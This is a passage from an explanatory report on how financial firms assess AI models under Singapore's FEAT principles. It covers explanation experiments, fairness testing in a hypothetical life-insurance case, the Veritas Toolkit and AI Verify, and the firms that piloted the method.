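People who learned more about the algorithm's reasoning felt more confident but were worse at catching faulty reasoning. Belton and colleagues suggest that participants who saw the rule checked whether the algorithm had followed it and gave less thought to whether it was a good rule. They did not design the experiment to test this hypothesis.

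The result casts some doubt on principle 13, under which customers can ask which data the firm used and how they affected the decision. An answer to both questions would resemble the version with factors and data, which did worse overall than the plain data list. However, the overall score depends on the mix of errors. Two of the three errors were faults in the algorithm's logic, and the version with factors and data did slightly better on the third, a false record. It might therefore do better overall at a bank with a sound model but mistakes in its records.

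Every group in the experiment also received some explanation, so the study can't show whether giving one is better than giving none. The participants had no loan at stake, and the algorithm was much simpler than many that lenders use. The study is good evidence that extra detail can mislead people, but weaker evidence about which letter a Singapore bank should send.

A sensible letter would give the main reasons and offer the full list of data the bank held, including data the model did not use. An applicant who sees that the model left out their income has something specific to challenge. The bank should rely on the validator rather than applicants to find faults in its logic, since about half of the participants missed one of the faults even with the data list.

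The study also suggests how to judge items T14 to T16. A survey asking customers whether a letter was clear is poor evidence, because the study's participants who felt best informed often did worse. The firm should instead give customers a few sample decisions, some of them wrong, and count how many errors they catch. It can test its call-centre staff the same way.

### When openness helps people cheat

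People can also use an explanation to evade the model. If an insurer reveals that it examines every claim above $5,000, a fraudster can claim $4,900. In one of the FEAT document's examples, a firm may therefore withhold explanations of a fraud detection model.

The exception is reasonable, but it disadvantages honest customers. The fictional insurer in the ethics assessment flagged 490 honest claimants along with 160 fraudsters. If it refuses a claim and says only that the claim "did not meet our criteria", an honest claimant doesn't know what evidence to send with an appeal.

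The insurer can avoid much of this conflict by explaining the decision without explaining the model. Its investigator had to find evidence beyond the score, and the refusal letter can describe that evidence, such as a repair invoice dated three days before the accident, without revealing which patterns triggered the flag. The customer can then show that the garage got the date wrong.

The FCA experiment gives some support for this approach. Participants did best overall when they were given a list of the data and its sources, without an explanation of how the algorithm weighed the data. An insurer could provide a similar list while keeping its thresholds secret, although it may also need to withhold a few sources, such as a tip from another insurer. The experiment concerned credit, so the insurer should test whether its own customers can use this information to contest a refusal.

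Firms may be tempted to extend the exception to other models. A useful test is whether someone could change the input without changing the underlying risk. A fraudster can easily split a large claim in two without making it any less fraudulent. But a borrower who learns that late payments count and starts paying on time has probably become a better risk. The argument for secrecy is therefore much weaker for most credit models, and the person who approves an exception under the firm's standards should ask for an example of how a customer could cheat.

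### Keeping explanations current

Explanations can go out of date even if nobody changes the model. Suppose a recession raises the average prediction for the bank's applicants from 8% to 11%. An applicant at 20% is now 9 points above average instead of 12, so the contributions must add up to less, and their order may change. If the bank still uses last year's comparison group, its letters will compare applicants with a group that no longer represents the people applying for its loans.

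For item T17, the bank could keep a set of 100 past applications and regenerate their explanations every quarter and after every change to the model. If the main reason changes for many of them, the bank should find out why before it sends the next letters. It also has to keep the old model and comparison group so that it can reconstruct its reasons if a customer appeals six months later.

### The published cases

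Document 4 contains the credit scoring and marketing cases, which test different parts of the method. A refused borrower may ask for an explanation, but a customer passed over for an offer won't know to ask, so marketing relies mostly on internal transparency. MAS's announcement gives no findings from these cases or from AXA's and UOB's. The same team wrote the method and applied it, so the cases don't show whether a bank could use it without that team's help.

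In 2023, Swiss Re assessed the transparency of its underwriting model. Its earlier fairness case used synthetic data and covered a simplified life insurance application, in which a model assessed risk for existing customers in Singapore. If the transparency assessment uses the same data, it can test whether explanations match the model, but not whether real applicants understand them.

In any of these cases, a reader should look for the comparison group, a check of the explanations against exact values or repeated runs, and evidence from the people who received them. Without these details, a chart of Shapley values doesn't show whether the explanations are accurate or useful.

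### Models too complex to explain well

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues are cautious about all techniques that explain a model after the fact. The explanations may misrepresent how the model reached its result and still look plausible, and a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation. They recommend using several methods together, because a single method may not be informative enough for a complex model.

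Large language models make the problem worse because they have billions of parameters and can give different answers to the same question. A model may also write out reasons for its answer, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that these do not necessarily reflect how it reached the answer. A bank should not present such reasons in a refusal letter as if they came from a Shapley calculation.

Transparency is also harder to assess when a firm buys its models. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which about half of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

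Even so, they don't want regulators to ban every model that is hard to explain. They would allow some that fall slightly short of the standard if those models perform clearly and significantly better than simpler ones. Firms would have to test the models' stability often, have people oversee them, and be ready to switch the models off. Developers would also have to justify choosing a complex model over a simple one.

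Accepting a less explainable model for greater accuracy is reasonable when the model helps a bank spot money laundering, where the main aim is better detection. It is harder to defend for loans. A more accurate model may refuse fewer good borrowers overall, but someone refused by mistake still needs a reason they can check, and under principle 13 they can ask for one. Before accepting a complex credit model, an assessor should ask how many fewer mistakes it makes than the best model the bank could explain properly. If the difference is small, the bank should use the simpler model.

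## How to test fairness, use the software and fit the assessment into a firm

A fairness test compares how often a model makes a particular mistake for different groups of people. Swiss Re and Accenture developed the method in Document 3A and tried it on life insurance underwriting, in which an insurer judges how risky an applicant is.

Its checks follow Steps 1 to 4 of the general procedure. The questions and evidence below are suggestions for applying them:

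| Stage | What the firm has to settle | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Which groups to compare, which mistake to count and how big a gap to accept | A record that someone approved before testing began |
| Data preparation | Whether the data leave out a group or repeat old biases | The number of people in each group, and how the firm knows who truly qualified |
| Building and validation | Whether the gap exceeds the limit, and how to reduce it | Results for every group, including the fixes the team rejected |
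| Deployment and monitoring | Whether the gap stays within the limit | The same measure, calculated on recent customers |

### The life insurance case

Swiss Re's *A journey into Responsible AI* describes a hypothetical insurer that wants to sell life cover to its existing customers in Singapore. The insurer uses a model to choose which of them to offer simplified underwriting, a quicker process for people who appear to be low-risk. The team used synthetic data to protect customers' privacy.

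The insurer compared the model's false negative rates across gender and ethnic groups. This rate is the share of qualifying customers whom the model failed to offer the simplified process. The insurer decided that the rate should not differ by more than 20% between groups, a limit it took from the four-fifths rule.

The model passed the fairness test for ethnicity, so the insurer took no action on it. It failed the test for gender because it missed qualified men more often than qualified women with a similar actuarial risk. After weighing fairness against performance, the insurer set different cut-off scores for men and women, which brought the gap within the limit.

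Swiss Re's account doesn't include the rates or the cost in accuracy, so the figures here are invented. Suppose the model scores 1,500 women and 1,500 men, of whom 1,000 in each group qualify. At first everyone needs a score of 70. The insurer then lowers the cut-off for men to 66:

| | Women, cut-off 70 | Men, cut-off 70 | Men, cut-off 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and offered | 900 | 860 | 890 |
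| Qualified but missed | 100 | 140 | 110 |
| Unqualified but offered | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Unqualified and not offered | 450 | 450 | 410 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 14% | 11% |
| Ratio to the women's rate | | 1.4 | 1.1 |

The ratio falls from 1.4 to 1.1, below the limit of 1.2. Thirty more qualified men get the offer, but so do 40 more men who should have gone through full underwriting.

Overall accuracy falls only slightly, from 88.7% to 88.3%, but this understates the harm because accuracy counts all mistakes equally. If the insurer doesn't offer the simplified process to a man who qualifies, it may lose a sale and he may lose some time. Offering it to a man with an undiagnosed heart condition could lead to a large claim that the premium doesn't cover. The insurer should therefore estimate the cost of each kind of mistake before it accepts the new cut-off.

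### Whether the insurer chose a good measure

The false negative rate suits underwriting better than a comparison of offer rates because, as in the loan example, comparing offer rates ignores differences in how many people qualify. PartnerRe's *What's Fair in Fairness Metrics* (2026) similarly argues that an equality-based approach would prevent insurers from distinguishing between risks. PartnerRe, a reinsurer, has a commercial interest in that argument. The false negative rate avoids the problem by comparing only people who qualify.

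The 20% limit is harder to defend. The four-fifths rule comes from American employment guidelines, under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The rule compares success rates, but the insurer compared the rates at which the model wrongly missed people. In the example, 86% of qualified men and 90% of qualified women get the offer at first. The ratio of those rates is 0.96, which easily passes the original rule, but the same model fails when the insurer compares misses instead.

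A ratio of error rates can also be too strict when mistakes are rare and too lenient when they are common. Rates of 1.5% and 1% give a ratio of 1.5 and fail, although the difference affects only 5 people in every 1,000. Rates of 58% and 50% give a ratio of 1.16 and pass, although the difference affects 80 in every 1,000. The insurer should also report the gap in percentage points.

Chance can also distort the ratio. Suppose a model misses exactly 10% of qualified people in both groups over the long run. If the insurer tests it on 200 qualified people from each group, chance alone will push the ratio beyond 1.2 more than half the time. With 1,000 in each group, this still happens about one time in six. When an ethnic group is small, a model could fail the test by chance, or pass it despite a real disadvantage to that group, so an assessor should ask for the group sizes and the margin of error.

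The insurer could also pass the test by treating women worse. If it raised the cut-off for women until the model missed 120 qualified women, the ratio would fall to 1.17. This would make 20 more qualified women miss out without helping any men. The fairness objective should therefore set a maximum false negative rate for each group as well as limit the gap between them.

All these calculations depend on knowing which customers truly qualified. A synthetic dataset can include this information by design, but a real insurer may lack it for customers it passed over, as a bank does for borrowers it refused. The insurer could put a random sample of customers through full underwriting, whatever their scores, and check the model against the results.

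Even a careful insurer may wrongly pass a fairness test if the formula is unsuitable. UNSW BusinessThink's *A four-step framework* reports that Fei Huang and Giles Hooker found such a flaw in the mathematics commonly used to test insurance prices for discrimination. Their finding concerns prices, so it doesn't show that the underwriting test is wrong, but an insurer that extends the method from offers to premiums has good reason to reconsider its choice of test.

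### Whether men and women should have different cut-offs

In the example, a man who scores 68 gets the offer, but a woman with the same score doesn't. She could reasonably object that the insurer has corrected one disadvantage by creating another. Document 3A distinguishes group fairness from personal fairness. Separate cut-offs narrow the gap between groups but can treat similar people differently.

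The best defence of the lower cut-off for men is that men and women with the same score may not be equally suitable. The insurer added 70 men by lowering the cut-off, and 30 of them (43%) qualified. It should compare them with women who scored between 66 and 70. If only 20% of those women qualified, a score of 68 understates how suitable men are, and the lower cut-off corrects for this. But if 43% of the women qualified too, the insurer is favouring men, and the woman has a strong complaint.

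An insurer that operates in several countries may not be allowed to use this solution everywhere. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *A Practical Guide to Navigating Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2024) says that the European Union and several US states bar insurers from setting car insurance rates by gender, even where the data show real differences. *Trustworthy AI in insurance* (2025) describes the European rule as requiring the same price for men and women with the same characteristics. These rules govern prices, and the hypothetical insurer changed only who could use a simpler process, but an insurer should still get legal advice before copying the solution abroad.

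Separate cut-offs also require the insurer to know each customer's gender when it makes the decision. Testing for ethnic bias requires ethnic data, but under privacy principles, firms should collect no more personal data than they need. Swiss Re lists this conflict and how to assess fairness across borders among the issues on which the industry and regulators need more clarity.

### How to use the toolkit

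The Veritas Toolkit automates the calculations. Accenture and Bank of China were the main developers of version 2.0, and BNY Mellon, DBS, OCBC and UOB helped test it, according to Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore-Led Industry Consortium Releases Toolkit For Responsible Use* (2023).

A developer installs the toolkit as a package for the programming language Python. PyPI's *Veritas Toolkit*, the package's page in the main public library of Python software, shows how to set it up for a credit model. The developer supplies the model, its predictions and probabilities, the data used to train and test it, and the true outcomes. They also name the personal attributes to test and say which group they consider privileged.

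A team may guess that last input wrong. An insurer worried about discrimination against women might not have expected its underwriting model to disadvantage men. It should look for gaps in both directions.

Other settings record the firm's judgement about fairness. The demonstration sets the fairness threshold to 80, which matches the four-fifths rule, and the "concern" to people who are eligible. These values are examples, and a firm that leaves them unchanged adopts the demonstration's fairness policy without choosing its own.

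The toolkit has seven functions:

| Function | What it does | How the life insurer could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate | Calculates the performance and fairness measures | Find the gap between men and women |
| Tradeoff | Shows how performance changes with fairness | See what a smaller gap would cost |
| Feature importance | Leaves out each protected attribute in turn and measures the effect | Learn whether the model needs gender as an input |
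| Root cause | Ranks the inputs that contribute to the bias | Look for an input that is standing in for gender |
| Mitigate | Applies one or more corrections | Compare separate cut-offs with other fixes |
| Explain | Produces explanations of the whole model and of single decisions | Supply evidence for the transparency assessment |
| Compile | Runs any functions the developer has skipped and saves all the results in one file | Keep the results with the approved version of the model |

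The evaluate function highlights one fairness measure as the main one, and the software picks it unless the user does. The insurer should name the measure it chose at the design stage, or it may have to defend a choice that nobody at the firm made.

The mitigate function offers three corrections. "Reweigh" changes how much each record influences the model's training, "correlation" weakens the link between the inputs and the protected attribute, and "threshold" adjusts the cut-offs, as the hypothetical insurer did.

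The root cause analysis is worth running before any of them. Suppose it shows that the model misses healthy men mainly because they see doctors less often and have thinner medical records. The insurer could then send a short health questionnaire to every customer with a thin record, whatever their gender. This might help the men without giving anyone a different cut-off.

The explain function can also chart how the average prediction changes as one input varies. It can shuffle an input's values between people to measure how much worse the model performs. Developers can follow sample notebooks for credit scoring, marketing and underwriting, and one notebook shows how to test a model written outside Python.

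The saved file contains numbers but not the reasoning behind them. The firm still has to record why it chose the measure, who accepted the trade-off and what the assessor said.

### What the software does for ethics and accountability

MAS said that version 2.0 includes the methods for ethics and accountability. But PyPI describes the package as a tool for fairness and transparency, and none of its seven functions assesses ethics or accountability.

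The consortium's earlier plans probably explain this. In slides that Télécom Paris published in 2021, MAS listed code for fairness and transparency but only a document for ethics and accountability. The package's own description is also "diagnosis tool", so MAS may have been counting other material as part of the toolkit.

A firm that installs this package still has to work through EA1 to EA8 by hand, so a complete set of toolkit results doesn't mean that the FEAT assessment is finished.

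### The AI Verify version and maintenance

AI Verify is Singapore's framework for testing AI in any industry. MAS planned to add the Veritas Toolkit to it as early as 2022, according to Mondo Visione. The result is a separate package, which AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* credits to AI Verify, MAS Veritas and the company Resaro.

This version has the same seven functions but saves the results in a format the AI Verify platform can read. It can also convert files from the original toolkit, so a bank doesn't have to repeat old tests. Developers can run it from the command line, which makes it easier to repeat a test when the model changes. They should check the settings first, because the published example describes a credit model as a regression in one setting and as a classification in another.

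AI Verify, the wider framework, covers things the Veritas software doesn't measure. Its eleven principles include accountability, security and human oversight. For each principle, a firm describes the outcome it wants, the process for reaching it and the evidence. For one check, the firm provides logs showing whether a person accepted or rejected the system's recommendation. An assessor could use these logs to find out whether the insurer's underwriters ever disagree with the model.

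A bank that uses AI outside financial decisions, for example to screen job applicants, can therefore keep all its results in one place. It would still need Document 3B, because AI Verify has no separate principle requiring an AI system to fit the firm's own values.

The original package looks dormant. As of December 2025, piwheels' *veritastool*, a page on another site that distributes Python software, listed version 2.0.2 from April 2023 as the latest release. The package's page lists compatibility with Python 3.8, 3.9 and 3.10. The newest of these, 3.10, was due to stop receiving security fixes in October 2026, so a bank's security team may not allow the package on its systems.

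A new user should start with the AI Verify version. Before relying on either version, the firm should calculate a few ratios by hand and check that they match the software's results.

### How seven firms fitted the method into their governance

A good test is of little use to a firm if the team can launch the model without looking at the result. In 2023, the consortium published a white paper on how BNY Mellon, DBS, HSBC, OCBC, Singlife, Standard Chartered and UOB tried to combine the Veritas method with their own governance. Mondo Visione reports three shared lessons, but not what each firm changed or found difficult.

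The first lesson was to use a consistent framework for responsible AI across countries. This is difficult because corrections such as the gender cut-offs may be acceptable in some countries but not in others. An international insurer could require every office to test the same groups and use the same measure, but let local lawyers decide which corrections are acceptable. If each office also chose its own measure, headquarters couldn't tell whether the model was fairer in Singapore or in London.

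The firms also recommended matching governance to risk. In an invented example, a bank with 300 models would need 4,500 working days to give each one a full 15-day assessment. Giving 30 models the full assessment, 70 a four-day version and 200 a half-day version would take 830 days. Swiss Re also points out that customers ultimately pay for assessments.

The third lesson concerned responsible AI practices and training for new AI professionals. It is fairly easy to teach developers to run the toolkit, but harder to teach them to notice when a ratio has improved because the model now treats women worse. As an exercise, a bank could show staff the invented underwriting results and ask whether they would approve the new cut-off.

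The simplest way to fit the method into a firm is to add it to the approvals that models already need. A bank's existing model committee could refuse to consider a high-risk model until it receives the fairness results and the assessor's comments, and could require a new test after every major change. A separate FEAT committee would add meetings, and a team might get approval from one committee before the other had found a problem.

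The three lessons are sensible, but they are weak evidence that the method works. HSBC, Standard Chartered and UOB helped write parts of the method, so they weren't neutral judges. More useful results would include how long each assessment took, how many models failed and what the firms changed.

### The Google Pay case

Google tried the method on the system that detects fraudulent payments in India on Google Pay, its payment app. Editorji's *Google Pay will now notify users about suspicious transactions* describes a version from late 2022 that looked for suspicious requests by studying the payment patterns of millions of users. The app displayed a warning in the user's chosen language and sometimes vibrated.

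Google's *Enabling world-class safety while scaling India's digital payments* describes a system that draws on more outside information, including reports from banks' fraud systems, a cybercrime helpline, the police and the telecommunications department. The assessment came before this description, so it may not have covered all these sources.

Fraud detection needs a different fairness measure from underwriting. A user loses money if the app misses a fraud, while an honest shopkeeper may lose a sale if the app wrongly warns a customer. Google could compare the rates of both errors across groups. It could also check whether people who use the app in different languages act on the warnings equally often, because a model with equal error rates would still protect some users poorly if they couldn't understand its warnings.

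Google also compared its own AI principles, processes and practices with the FEAT methods. MAS announced this work without giving details or results. Google's principles at the time included avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, so they partly overlap with FEAT. The comparison would be most useful where it revealed gaps. For instance, principle 10 would require a way for a shopkeeper to challenge a fraud warning, and a company that promises accountability may not have one.

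### Evidence of adoption since 2023

IBM, SAS and other vendors worked with MAS to build the Veritas toolkit into their products. The Veritas package is also one of 13 projects on the AI Verify Foundation's PyPI page.

None of this shows how many firms use the toolkit. A bank may buy software from SAS and never use the fairness functions. The seven pilots are better evidence because named firms tried the method, but the pilots took place before the June 2023 release. Neither MAS nor the consortium appears to have published a later count of firms using the method or of the models they have assessed. Banks rarely publish internal reviews of their models, so actual use may be higher than the public record shows.

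Real cases are scarce too. After phase one, the lawyers Jamieson and Lai wrote in *Fairness principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics* that it remained to be seen how the fairness principles would fare "beyond simulated studies". The life insurance case didn't settle this, because it also used synthetic data. Swiss Re said in 2022 that it had helped insurers in South East Asia launch similar solutions, with four models in use, but it didn't say whether any of the models had been through the fairness test.
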